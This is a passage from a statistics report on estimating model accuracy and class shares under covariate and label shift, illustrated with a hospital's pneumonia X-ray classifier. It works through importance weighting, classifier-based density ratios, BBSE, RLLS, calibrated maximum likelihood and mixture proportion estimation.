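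One response is *trimming*, or dropping the inputs where overlap is poor. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of the pooled data with e(x) between η and 1 − η is at most the error rate of the best source-versus-target classifier divided by η. If that classifier is 99.9 percent accurate and η is 0.1, at most 1 percent of the data can remain. Trimming also changes what is estimated, since the hospital would learn only how well its own classifier does on the January images that resemble August's.

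### Estimating the weights with a classifier

In practice the hospital does not know w(x). Estimating p(x) and q(x) separately is hopeless for images, but a classifier can estimate the ratio directly. Train it to tell source images from target images, using equal numbers of each, and let s(x) be its estimate of the probability that x came from the target. The correct value is s(x) = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), so

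w(x) = s(x) / (1 − s(x)).

For example, an image to which the classifier assigns a 75 percent probability of being from January gets a weight of 3. The method needs no pneumonia labels and no model of what X-rays look like, but the classifier's probabilities must be calibrated, because an accurate classifier can still get the size of the ratio wrong.

This becomes a problem when source and target are easy to tell apart. A weight of 1,000 corresponds to a probability of 0.999 and a weight of 10,000 to 0.9999. On a January image, the logarithmic loss differs by only 0.0009 between the two, so training gives little information about which is right. If the classifier separates the two samples perfectly, it can keep lowering its training loss by making all its scores more extreme. The weights of the August images then all shrink towards zero, and their relative sizes mean little. A flexible network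 may separate the samples perfectly even when p and q are identical, by memorizing which image came from which sample, so its weights also need a check on images outside its training set.

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call the failure at large gaps the *density-chasm problem*. They find that it typically appears once the KL divergence exceeds about 20 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). In the Gaussian example, the divergence reaches 20 nats at 4,000 coordinates.

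To show that sampling error alone can make the estimated ratio inaccurate, they estimated the ratio between two one-dimensional normal distributions with standard deviations of 1 and one millionth. The classifier had the correct form and one unknown parameter, which they fitted by grid search, so neither a wrong model nor poor optimization could explain the error. With 10,000 samples from each distribution, the estimate was still far off, and over the range they tested, exponentially larger samples reduced the error only linearly.

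Their remedy is to replace one easy classification problem with several hard ones. They create intermediate datasets by gradually blending samples from one distribution with samples from the other, for instance as √(1 − α²) x₀ + α x_m, with α rising from 0 to 1. Classifiers then estimate the ratio between each dataset and the next, and the product of these ratios is the ratio between the two ends:

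p₀(x)/p_m(x) = [p₀(x)/p₁(x)] × [p₁(x)/p₂(x)] × … × [p_{m−1}(x)/p_m(x)].

In the one-dimensional test, this method gave a better estimate from 100 samples than a single classifier gave from 100,000. For pairs of high-dimensional normal distributions, it remained accurate up to a divergence of 80 nats with 320 variables, while a single classifier became badly inaccurate above 20 nats. Why the method generalizes so well is an open question, since each classifier trains on its own pair of blended datasets but must then estimate a ratio for every input.

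Better ratio estimates do not remove the difficulty with weighting, though. The Gaussian example lost nearly all of its data even with the exact weights. At 80 nats, the sample size required by the theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis is about 10³⁵. Rhodes and colleagues tested their method on other uses of the ratio, such as measuring the dependence between variables and building generative models, which do not require averaging a loss weighted by the ratio.

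Newer estimators can also work poorly when overlap is poor. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) reports that its method may perform poorly when the two distributions have separate supports, and it recommends plotting a histogram of the estimated log ratios for each sample to check whether the two overlap. In the Gaussian example with 100 coordinates, the histograms would be centered at −0.5 and 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, so they would overlap heavily. With 50,176 coordinates, the centers would be at −251 and 251 with a standard deviation of only 22, so the histograms would not overlap.

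### Weights in the training of deep networks

The weighting identity applies to a fixed classifier, but practitioners also use it for training, by choosing the h that minimizes the weighted loss on the source data. With deep networks, this raises a separate problem even when the weights are moderate and correct. A large network can usually fit its training set perfectly, and when the loss is close to zero at every training point, the weighted loss is also close to zero, whatever the weights are.

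Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how much the weights matter. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, split evenly between the two classes. They weighted the classes, as one would under label shift, rather than individual inputs. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favor of one class to 256:1 in favor of the other. For each weighting, they trained the network from nine random starting points for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data.

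Early in training, the weights had a large effect on how often the network answered "dog", but by the end there was no clear relationship. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over the nine runs at each setting and found that, for the average test image, 82 percent of the 17 settings agreed on the label. When only the random starting point differed, 78 percent of the runs agreed. So changing the weights by a factor of thousands seems to have mattered no more than restarting the training, although the majority votes raised the 82 percent figure somewhat.

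The pattern also held when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5 percent of the training labels, and when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases. With BERT, the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. People usually train BERT for three or four epochs, so the weights could still matter in ordinary use. L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the weights' influence, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Removing examples of one class from the training set did change the predictions. They concluded that practitioners should be cautious about weighting deep networks. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* later repeated several of the experiments, with similar results.

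Theory about linear classifiers suggests an explanation. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually approaches the boundary with the widest margin. Giving a point a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies do not move that boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) analyzes how the weights affect convergence speed in this setting.

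But this argument depends on the loss function, as Wang, Chatterji and colleagues pointed out in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021). Let z be the margin by which the classifier gets a point right. The logistic loss falls off like e^(−z), and multiplying it by the weight w gives e^(−(z − log w)), which shifts the margin by log w. As training continues and the margins grow without limit, this constant shift becomes negligible. If the loss falls off like 1/z instead, multiplying by w is equivalent to dividing the margin by w, and this effect doesn't shrink as the margins grow.

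Wang and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent on such a loss approaches a boundary that does depend on the weights. They also trained deep networks on two image datasets, continuing after the networks reached 100 percent training accuracy. The first dataset had 10 cats for every dog in the training set and equal numbers of each in the test set. The second had photographs of faces, with a different mix of hair color and gender in training and testing. On both datasets, weighting helped significantly more with the new loss than with the standard one, with gains in test accuracy of up to 9 percent. Stopping training early made weighting more effective with either loss.

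The weights that worked best were the true ratios raised to a power greater than 1. The theorem uses the cube, and Wang and colleagues used powers of 1.5 or 2 in their experiments. With such weights, the training loss is no longer an unbiased estimate of the target risk, so the identity at the start of this section does not justify them. They are better seen as a way of steering training.

The hospital can still use weights to evaluate a network. The network still makes mistakes on August images outside the training set, and the weights determine how much each mistake counts.

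### A correct model needs no weights

*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that estimating a target average from source labels has no efficient solution in general. An efficient solution requires restricting either the densities, as strict overlap does, or the function that connects inputs to outcomes. The second restriction, on p(y|x), can make importance weights unnecessary.

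Suppose the analyst fits a parametric model that is *well-specified*, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives exactly the true p(y|x). That setting is then the best one for every distribution of inputs, so weighting corrects no bias and only adds noise. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that under certain regularity conditions ordinary maximum likelihood, using only the source data and no weights, is optimal up to a constant factor. With n source examples, its excess loss on the target is of order

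Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

up to a logarithmic factor. Here I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the source and target, and Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The theorem does not require the weights to be bounded.

In the Gaussian example, shifting every coordinate by 0.1 raises the trace for linear regression from d to 1.01d. The error bound of unweighted regression therefore rises by only 1 percent, even though at d = 1,000 the same shift reduces the effective sample size under importance weighting to 0.005 percent of the actual sample size.

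Ge and colleagues argue that their assumption of a well-specified model is increasingly realistic, since large modern models are flexible enough to satisfy it approximately. If the model is misspecified, however, the best fit to the source may be a poor fit to the target. For instance, the straight line that best fits a curve depends on where the data lie. They show that under misspecification, weighted maximum likelihood is optimal in certain worst cases, provided the weights are bounded.

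A model also needs more than the ability to represent the truth. The basic form of the theorem requires the training loss to have a single minimum, a condition deep networks generally don't meet. A network flexible enough to represent any labeling rule can fit the August images in many ways that give different predictions on images unlike them. Ge and colleagues cite work proving that, for a large class of smooth functions, unweighted fitting is suboptimal and truncated weights are optimal if the expected squared weight is finite. The benefit of a well-specified model comes from having few enough parameters for the source data to determine them all, which also fixes the predictions where the source has no data.

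### Weighting features instead of inputs

A less demanding approach is to compute the weights from a small set of features R(x) instead of the whole input. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) first train a network to extract features that predict the source labels. They then use a classifier to estimate the ratio of target to source density in feature space, and fit a weighted predictor to the features.

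This makes the ratio easier to estimate. In their bounds, the number of features replaces the number of inputs in the exponent that determines how fast the error falls. For functions with two bounded derivatives, halving the bound takes about 128 times as much data with ten features, but 2^25,090 times as much with 50,176 pixels. The weights also become more even, because the weight of a feature value is the average weight of all source inputs that share it. If the label in the Gaussian example depended on only 10 of the 1,000 coordinates, weights based on those 10 would leave an effective sample of 90 percent.

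Jiao and colleagues compared four variants on six synthetic and real datasets, and the method had the highest average accuracy of the four. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) instead obtains the ratio from a model that has already learned to match images with text, so there is no separate ratio estimator to train. Training images that fit a written description of the target get larger weights, but the weights can reflect only the differences that the model's features capture.

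The approach assumes that the features are *sufficient*, meaning that once we know R(x), the rest of the image adds no information about the label. If they are not, covariate shift can hold for the images but not for the features. Suppose a feature records only whether an X-ray has a cloudy patch, and radiologists diagnose pneumonia in 90 percent of images with one type of patch and 10 percent of those with another. If the two types are equally common in August, half of the cloudy images are labeled "pneumonia". If the first type makes up only a fifth of the cloudy images in January, 26 percent are. The radiologists still read each image the same way, but the probability of the label given the feature has nearly halved, and weights based on the feature cannot correct for that. The general error bound of Jiao and colleagues therefore includes terms for lost information and for this kind of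 mismatch.

D'Amour and colleagues also note that if the outcome depends on the variables only through some summary, that summary is sufficient and only it needs to overlap. For instance, a network might give images from the new scanner much the same features as images from the old one, so that every January feature value also occurs in August even though the images themselves do not overlap. But the August labels contain no evidence about how radiologists read images from the new scanner, so they cannot show that the features are still sufficient there.

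## Label shift: estimating class shares through a classifier

In this section y is again the disease itself, as confirmed by a laboratory test, so label shift is plausible. Under covariate shift, the hospital had to find a weight for every possible image. Under label shift, the weight depends only on the class,

w_j = q(y=j) / p(y=j),

so with k classes there are only k unknown numbers, however many pixels the images have.

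### Why fitting densities fails on images

January's images are a mixture of the class-conditional distributions:

q(x) = Σ_j q(y=j) p(x|y=j)

An obvious method is to estimate each p(x|y=j) from the labeled August images and then find the shares for which the mixture best fits the January images. The shares are identified if the class-conditional distributions are *linearly independent*, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights allowed.

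*Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) bounds the error of this method. Up to a constant, the squared error in the shares is at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the target sample grows. The second is the largest squared Hellinger distance between a true class-conditional distribution and its estimate, and adding January images does not reduce it. Hellinger distance measures how much two distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1.

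For images, the second term is usually too large. Suppose the pixels were independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the hospital had to estimate only their means. With 1,250 X-rays per class, each mean would typically be off by about 0.03. Over 50,176 pixels, these errors add up to a squared Hellinger distance of about 0.99, which makes the bound useless. Lecestre also points out that a fairly good density estimate can still be useless here. If two classes look much alike, their average approximates both fairly well, but using it for both makes the mixture the same whatever the shares are, so the shares can't be estimated.

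Kernel mean matching avoids estimating densities, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of images. Lipton and colleagues could not run the existing code on more than about 8,000 images. Using all 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, would have taken over 400 times as long as using 8,000.

### Black Box Shift Estimation

Lipton and colleagues proposed Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE) in 2018, which replaces each image with a classifier's prediction. Let f be any fixed classifier, and let A_ij be the probability that f predicts class i for a source image of class j.

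The prediction depends only on the image. If January's pneumonia images have the same distribution as August's, then f must flag the same fraction of them, and likewise for every other class. So label shift implies

q(f(x)=i | y=j) = A_ij.

Summing over the true classes gives the share of target images for which f predicts class i:

q(f(x)=i) = Σ_j A_ij q(y=j)

Write b for the vector of predicted shares and π for the vector of true shares. Then b = Aπ, and if A is invertible,

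π = A⁻¹ b.

The hospital can estimate everything on the right-hand side. It estimates b by running f on January's images and counting the predictions. It estimates A by running f on labeled August images held out of training, since a network's error rates on its own training images are usually too low.

This answers the question from the start of the report, where f flagged 0.1 percent of patients in August and 5 percent in January. Suppose f detects half of all pneumonia cases. For the share it flagged in August to match the true share, it must also flag about 0.05 percent of healthy patients. The share of patients with pneumonia in January is then (0.05 − 0.0005) / (0.5 − 0.0005), or 9.9 percent, about twice the share f flagged.

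Lipton and colleagues write the same equations with the joint probabilities C_ij = p(f(x)=i, y=j), which are the entries of A multiplied by the source class shares. The system then becomes b = Cw, and its solution gives the weights directly. The hospital can use the weights to retrain the classifier, with the difficulties that deep networks bring, or it can correct the existing predictions with Bayes' rule:

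q(y=i|x) = w_i p(y=i|x) / Σ_j w_j p(y=j|x)

Now that 9.9 percent of patients are sick, an image that a calibrated August model gave a 1 percent chance of pneumonia has a 53 percent chance.

Epidemiologists published a forerunner of the formula for the class shares in 1966, for use with screening tests. Lipton and colleagues learned of it after submitting their paper, which contributed a proof of consistency, an error bound and the idea of using a trained network to reduce an image to a single prediction.

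### What the classifier has to get right

BBSE can work with an inaccurate classifier, as long as A is invertible. For example, a classifier that calls every sick patient healthy and every healthy patient sick has zero accuracy, but its A is invertible, and the hospital can get the exact share of sick patients by swapping the two counts. The classifier also doesn't need to be calibrated, because basic BBSE uses only the predicted class and measures the error rates directly.

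What matters is that different class shares always lead to different predicted shares, which is what invertibility means. With two classes, A is invertible whenever f flags sick and healthy patients at different rates. With more classes, the condition is harder to see. Lipton and colleagues say that it holds if f predicts each class more often for images of that class than for images of any other. That is true for two or three classes, but it can fail for four:

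| Predicted class | True class 1 | True class 2 | True class 3 | True class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

This classifier is right 40 percent of the time on every class, compared with 25 percent for guessing. But if classes 1 and 3 each gain five percentage points and classes 2 and 4 each lose five, the predicted shares do not change. Having f be right more than half the time on every class guarantees invertibility.

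A common failure is that f never predicts a rare class, which leaves a row of zeros in A. Lipton and colleagues suggest averaging the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its predictions, because the probability of a rare class can rise without becoming the largest. Another option is to merge the classes that f cannot distinguish. The hospital then learns their combined share, but not how it divides between them.

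BBSE also requires every target class to occur in the source, since otherwise A has no column for that class. The labels must come from a list of classes, because A cannot be built for labels that are arbitrary numbers or sentences.

### How a weak classifier amplifies noise

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.9, meaning that it flags 90 percent of sick patients, and a false positive rate of 0.1. It flags 26 percent of the target. Then

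0.26 = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), so π = (0.26 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.20.

Dividing by 0.8 multiplies any sampling error in the 26 percent by 1.25. If the rates were 0.55 and 0.45, the hospital would divide by 0.1, which would multiply the error by 10.

| | Rates 0.9 and 0.1 | Rates 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged when 20% are sick | 26% | 47% |
| Noise multiplied by | 1.25 | 10 |
| Standard error with 1,000 target images | 1.7 points | 15.8 points |

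With the weaker classifier, about one sample in ten would give a negative estimate of the share, and matching the better classifier's precision would take about 83 times as many target images. Laboratory tests on 1,000 random January patients would give a standard error of 1.3 points, so using the better classifier instead loses surprisingly little precision.

These figures treat A as known, but the hospital must estimate it, and in the outbreak example this is the larger problem. A sample of 10,000 August patients would include only about ten pneumonia cases from which to estimate the sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is 50 percent, the standard error is 16 percentage points. An estimate one standard error too low would raise the January figure from 9.9 to 14.5 percent, and an estimate one standard error too high would lower it to 7.5 percent, however many January images the hospital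 had.

### The error bound

With more than two classes, the smallest singular value of C, σ_min, takes the place of the difference between the two rates. It is the minimum length of Cv over all vectors v of length 1, so solving the equations can multiply an error in b by up to 1/σ_min.

Suppose the hospital has n labeled source images outside the training set and m unlabeled target images. Lipton and colleagues prove that if n > 80 log(n)/σ_min², then

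‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ_min²) (‖w‖² log(n)/n + k log(m)/m)

with probability at least 1 − 3kn⁻¹⁰ − 2km⁻¹⁰. Here ŵ is the estimate of the weights and c is a constant. The first term comes from the error in C and grows with the size of the shift. The second comes from the error in the predicted shares. The number of pixels does not appear anywhere. It can matter only through σ_min, which the hospital can estimate from its labeled data.

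If the source is half sick and half healthy, σ_min is 0.4 for the better classifier in the table and 0.05 for the weaker one. The bound on the squared error is therefore 64 times larger for the weaker classifier, and the minimum n rises from about 4,200 to about 410,000.

The theorem is a poor guide to the sample size needed in practice. For a perfect classifier, σ_min equals the share of the rarest class in the source, which is 0.001 for the hospital. The theorem would then require about 1.7 billion labeled X-rays, even though a perfect classifier needs no correction and the hospital could just count its predictions. Rare classes are still a problem for imperfect classifiers, as the ten pneumonia cases show. Lipton and colleagues recommend collecting equal numbers from each class when one can choose which examples to label.

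They also suggest choosing the classifier with the largest σ_min on held-out source data. If even that value is below a preset threshold, their algorithm sets all the weights to 1 and makes no correction.

### Regularized Learning under Label Shifts

That threshold is crude because the algorithm either uses the estimated weights in full or discards them. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proposed a more gradual method, RLLS. It estimates θ = w − 1, which is zero for every class if nothing has shifted.

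1. Subtract the predicted class shares in the source from those in the target. Call the difference d. Under label shift, d = Cθ.
2. Choose the θ that minimizes ‖Cθ − d‖ + Δ‖θ‖, using the estimates of C and d. The second part is a penalty that pulls the answer towards "no shift". In theory, Δ is an upper limit on the error in the estimate of C.
3. Set the weights to 1 + λθ, with λ between 0 and 1. A small λ means that the analyst has little confidence in the estimate.
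4. Train a classifier on the source data with these weights.

The penalty uses the length of θ rather than its square, because a squared penalty could shrink large shifts too much. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove an error bound that still contains 1/σ_min but holds for any number of labeled images. They calculate that it improves on the earlier bound by a factor of about k.

They also derive a rule for when to use the weights. Ignoring constants and logarithms, λ should be 1 if

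m ≥ 1 / (θ_max² (σ_min − 1/√n)²)

and 0 otherwise, where θ_max is the largest shift that the analyst expects. Take a shift from 50 to 20 percent sick, with 10,000 labeled images. The rule recommends using the weights from about 9 target images on with the better classifier in the table, but only from about 870 with the weaker one.

The theory leaves some tuning to the user. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues got better estimates in their experiments with a penalty one hundredth of the theoretical size. The method has still become a common choice, and Garg and colleagues used it as the default estimator of class shares in their 2023 benchmark, *RLSbench*.

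### Maximum likelihood without densities

BBSE discards information by counting an image as positive whether f assigns it a 55 or a 99 percent chance of pneumonia. Maximum Likelihood Label Shift (MLLS), which Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker introduced in 2002, uses the probabilities themselves.

It starts from the same mixture as the direct method. The log-likelihood of the target images x₁, …, x_m is

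Σ_t log Σ_j q(y=j) p(x_t|y=j).

This seems to require the densities again, but Bayes' rule lets us replace p(x|y=j) with p(y=j|x) p(x) / p(y=j). The factor p(x) is then the same for every class and does not depend on the unknown shares, so it has no effect on which shares are best. What remains is to maximize

Σ_t log Σ_j w_j p(y=j|x_t),

where the classifier's output takes the place of p(y=j|x_t). The only density over images has dropped out of the problem.

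The usual algorithm is expectation–maximization. It starts by assuming that the target shares equal the source shares, and then repeats two steps:

1. Correct the classifier's probabilities for each target image with Bayes' rule, using the current estimate of the shares.
2. Average the corrected probabilities over all target images. The averages are the new estimate.

If half of the source patients are sick and the classifier has rates 0.9 and 0.1, a source patient has a 90 percent chance of disease after a positive prediction and a 10 percent chance after a negative one. If 26 percent of target predictions are positive, successive updates lower the estimated share of sick target patients from 50 percent to 30.8, 24.3 and 21.9 percent. The estimate converges to 20 percent, which is also the result of inverting A.

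Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, proved that the log-likelihood is concave, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. Each iteration takes time proportional to the number of images times the number of classes. The method needs no retraining and has no penalty to tune.

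### Why maximum likelihood needs calibration

MLLS takes the classifier's probabilities at face value. Suppose the classifier in the last example is overconfident and reports 99 and 1 percent where the correct figures are 90 and 10. The algorithm then settles at 25.5 percent instead of 20, and more target images will not help. In general, if the classifier's true error rate is e and it behaves as if the rate were c, the estimate is off by

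(1 − 2π)(e − c) / (1 − 2c).

The error is zero when there is no shift (π = 0.5) and grows with the size of the shift. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses an example like this to show that miscalibration can make MLLS inconsistent.

They also prove that the estimator is consistent if the confusion matrix built from the classifier's probabilities is invertible and the classifier is *canonically calibrated*. Canonical calibration means that among all source images that receive the same full list of class probabilities, the classes occur in exactly those proportions. Calibrating each class separately is not enough.

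The proof applies the argument behind BBSE to a richer summary of the image, the list z of probabilities that f assigns to x. Since z depends only on x, label shift holds for z as well. If f is canonically calibrated, its output equals p(y|z), so MLLS is ordinary maximum likelihood with z as the data. The classifier therefore does not have to output the true p(y|x). But calibration alone is not enough, because a classifier that outputs the overall class shares as its probabilities for every image is perfectly calibrated, yet its confusion matrix is not invertible.

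Neural networks are usually not calibrated after training, so Alexandari and colleagues correct their predicted probabilities. A network computes a score s_i for each class and makes the probability of that class proportional to exp(s_i). The standard fix, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same number T, which makes the network more or less confident overall. Alexandari and colleagues found that this often left the average predicted probability of a class different from the class's actual share. Their version, bias-corrected temperature scaling, also adds a separate adjustment β_i for each class, so the probability is proportional to exp(s_i/T + β_i). They fit T and the adjustments on held-out source data.

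In the same paper, Alexandari and colleagues recommend estimating the source shares p(y=j) in the algorithm by averaging the classifier's predictions on held-out source data, rather than by counting labels. They prove that, of the two methods, only averaging makes the algorithm return the source shares when nothing has shifted. With counted labels, a biased classifier can produce an apparent shift where there is none.

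### Where the advantage of maximum likelihood comes from

Garg and colleagues tested whether MLLS gets better results than BBSE because it maximizes a likelihood. They replaced each prediction with the class frequencies among source images that received the same predicted class, then applied maximum likelihood to these new predictions. The new predictions are calibrated but coarse, and they contain only the information in the confusion matrix. This hybrid method performed about as well as BBSE and clearly worse than MLLS with bias-corrected temperature scaling. The advantage of MLLS therefore comes from its finer probabilities, and the choice between solving equations and maximizing a likelihood hardly matters.

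A simulation with two normal distributions supports this explanation. Garg and colleagues started from the exact probabilities, grouped them into bins and replaced each one with the average for its bin. The error fell as the number of bins increased. With real data, adding bins eventually stops reducing the error, because a calibration method with many bins will overfit a limited number of labeled images.

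Their error bound has one term that shrinks like 1/√m as the number m of target images grows, and another proportional to the calibration error. Both terms are larger when a certain eigenvalue is small, much as the BBSE bound is larger when σ_min is small. More labeled source data can reduce the calibration error, but only to the lowest level the chosen calibration method can achieve.

### The original experiments

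The early experiments all created label shift by resampling the classes of standard datasets. The label shift assumption therefore held by construction, and the results show how well the estimators work when it is true.

Lipton and colleagues began with the simpler task of detecting a shift. They trained a small network on 20,000 MNIST digits and removed some of the 5s from the source. When half of the 5s were missing, comparing the network's outputs on source and target detected the shift more reliably than a kernel test on the images. For estimation, they drew random target shares from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls the size of the shift. Over 20 runs per setting, the error of BBSE fell faster with sample size than that of kernel mean matching, which they ran only five times because it was so slow. On CIFAR-10, BBSE improved accuracy over an uncorrected classifier, the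 only method they could compare it with. They caution that BBSE did worse than the baseline on extremely small datasets, because it must reserve half of the labeled data for estimating C.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues found RLLS better than BBSE in all their settings on the same two datasets. For large shifts and large target samples, its error in the weights was about a tenth of the baselines', and the resulting classifiers were up to 20 percent more accurate. In one MNIST experiment with 1,000 source images, ignoring the weights worked best with very few target images, an intermediate λ with 10 to 500, and the full weights with more than 1,000. In some other cases, a classifier trained without weights outperformed both methods.

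Alexandari and colleagues found that calibrated MLLS performed better than both methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of retinas from diabetic patients. Garg and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 simulated datasets per setting. In their simulation and on MNIST and CIFAR-10, MLLS had the lowest squared error for every size of shift and every target sample size they tried, by a factor of 2 to 10 depending on the shift.

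*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes the confusion-matrix and maximum-likelihood approaches as the state of the art among methods that use a trained classifier's outputs.

### Efficiency and finite samples

Chow (2022), in *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification*, constructed an estimator called SELSE and proved that, in large samples, it has the smallest variance in a broad family that includes the confusion-matrix and maximum-likelihood methods. In his experiments, SELSE was competitive with the existing methods and often better, especially when there were far more target images than source images.

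For MLLS with a canonically calibrated classifier and linearly independent classes, Lecestre proves that with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ),

‖π̂ − π‖₁² ≤ K (k log(m/k) + ξ) / m.

π̂ is the estimated vector of shares, and ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute errors over the classes. Apart from the logarithm, the error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√m. The constant K depends on how well the classifier separates the classes, so a calibrated but uninformative classifier needs far more data than an informative one. The theorem is also not useful for choosing a sample size, because one of the constants in the proof is 2.1 million.

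### A good classifier as a premise

All of these results take the classifier as given. Lipton and colleagues assume label shift, the presence of every target class in the source, and access to a classifier with an invertible confusion matrix. No general theory implies that we should be able to obtain such a classifier for images.

The known worst-case results are in fact discouraging. Maity, Sun and Banerjee (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Approaches to the Label Shift Problem*, studied two-class problems in which the only restrictions are mild ones, such as a limit on how abruptly the class densities can change. They compared the error rate of a learned target classifier with that of the best possible one. For the best learning method, the worst-case gap is of order

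(max{n^(−2α/(2α+d)), 1/m})^((1+β)/2),

where d is now the number of input variables, α measures smoothness, and β measures how rarely inputs fall close to the boundary between the classes. The term 1/m is the cost of not knowing the class shares, and it does not depend on d. The other term is the cost of learning to classify at all. With α = 1 and 50,176 pixels, halving it takes about 2^25,089 times as many labeled images. (The theorem treats d as fixed, so this is only an illustration.) Maity and colleagues also prove that the approach of Lipton and colleagues attains the best possible rate, but that rate includes the first term.

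Identification guarantees that a suitable classifier exists. If the class-conditional distributions are linearly independent, the exact probabilities p(y|x) give an invertible confusion matrix. But training still has to find a good enough approximation to these probabilities. For example, suppose each image looks like random noise and has its label hidden in it by strong encryption. The two classes do not overlap, so the class shares are identified and a perfect classifier exists. Without the key, however, nobody could train it, and any classifier they could train would flag both classes at almost the same rate. Real X-rays are evidently not like this, but we know that from experience with trained networks rather than from a theorem.

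To use BBSE, the hospital measures its network's error rates on held-out August images. If the resulting matrix is safely invertible, the error bound applies, and the hospital does not need to explain why the network can recognize pneumonia. For a new kind of image or a new disease, nobody can guarantee before measuring that the matrix will be safely invertible. The August data also cannot show whether the same error rates still hold in January, which depends on label shift.

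A classifier can be poor even when the class shares are estimated well. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues bound the target error of the retrained classifier, but only relative to the best classifier of the chosen type, which may be poor. Suppose again that the classifier has rates 0.55 and 0.45. If the hospital knows these rates exactly and has a million January images, it can estimate the share of sick patients to within about half a percentage point. But when 20 percent of patients are sick, a positive prediction raises a patient's chance of having pneumonia only to 23 percent.

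## A class the source never contained

If some January patients have a disease that nobody had in August, the confusion matrix A has no column for it, and inverting A would assign those patients to the old classes. The hospital needs another way to estimate how common the new disease is.

The simplest version of the problem treats everything in the August archive as one known class. Let p(x) be the distribution of August's images, and suppose that January's images are a mixture

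q(x) = α p(x) + (1 − α) g(x),

where g is the distribution of images of the new disease and α is the known class's share. The hospital has samples from p and q but none from g. Statisticians call the task of estimating α *mixture proportion estimation*. Learning to separate the two classes from the same data is *positive-unlabeled learning*, with the known class as the "positive" one.

### Why the share is not identified

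Suppose that 10 percent of January patients have the new disease. The images would have the same distribution if 40 percent had it and three quarters of those patients had X-rays just like August's. In general, for any γ between 0 and α,

q = (α − γ) p + (1 − α + γ) g′, where g′ = (γ p + (1 − α) g) / (1 − α + γ).

The data therefore cannot rule out any smaller α, even zero. They can rule out larger ones, because for any region S of images with p(S) > 0,

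q(S)/p(S) = α + (1 − α) g(S)/p(S) ≥ α.

Each region's ratio is an upper limit on α, and the smallest ratio is the tightest limit. In the cough example, 94.9 percent of patients did not cough in August and 91.25 percent did not in January, a ratio of 0.961. If a new disease caused the change, at least 3.9 percent of January patients must have it. The true figure is 3.9 percent if everyone with the disease coughs. If only 80 percent of them do, it is 4.9 percent, but the ratio is still 0.961.

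The usual remedy is to assume *irreducibility*, which means that g is not a mixture containing p, so no γ > 0 and distribution r satisfy g = γp + (1 − γ)r. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) explains that α then equals the smallest ratio. For the cough data, irreducibility means that everyone with the new disease coughs.

That is a strong assumption about a disease nobody has studied, since mild cases may well have normal X-rays. If the assumption fails, the smallest ratio still gives a lower limit on the share of patients with the new disease. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, argue that a lower limit is effectively the best one can get in that case.

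A stronger condition is that some region is *pure*, meaning it contains known images but no new ones. The ratio in that region is exactly α. Irreducibility does not require a pure region. Suppose each image is a single number, with a standard normal distribution in the known class and a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and the same variance in the new one. The ratio g(x)/p(x) approaches zero as x falls but never reaches it, so irreducibility holds although no region is pure. Only about 1 in 32,000 known images lie below −4, and the share of new images there is still 11 percent as large.

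Irreducibility fails if the new class has the larger variance. For example, if its mean and standard deviation are both 2, g(x)/p(x) never drops below 0.26, and a new class that makes up 10 percent of the target appears to make up 7.4 percent.

### When the informative region is tiny

If a pure region contained 1 in 10,000 known images and α were 0.9, the hospital would need about 170 million images from each month to estimate α with a standard error of one percentage point, even if it knew exactly where the region was. If the region contained 20 percent of the known images, the hospital would need about 70,000 from each month.

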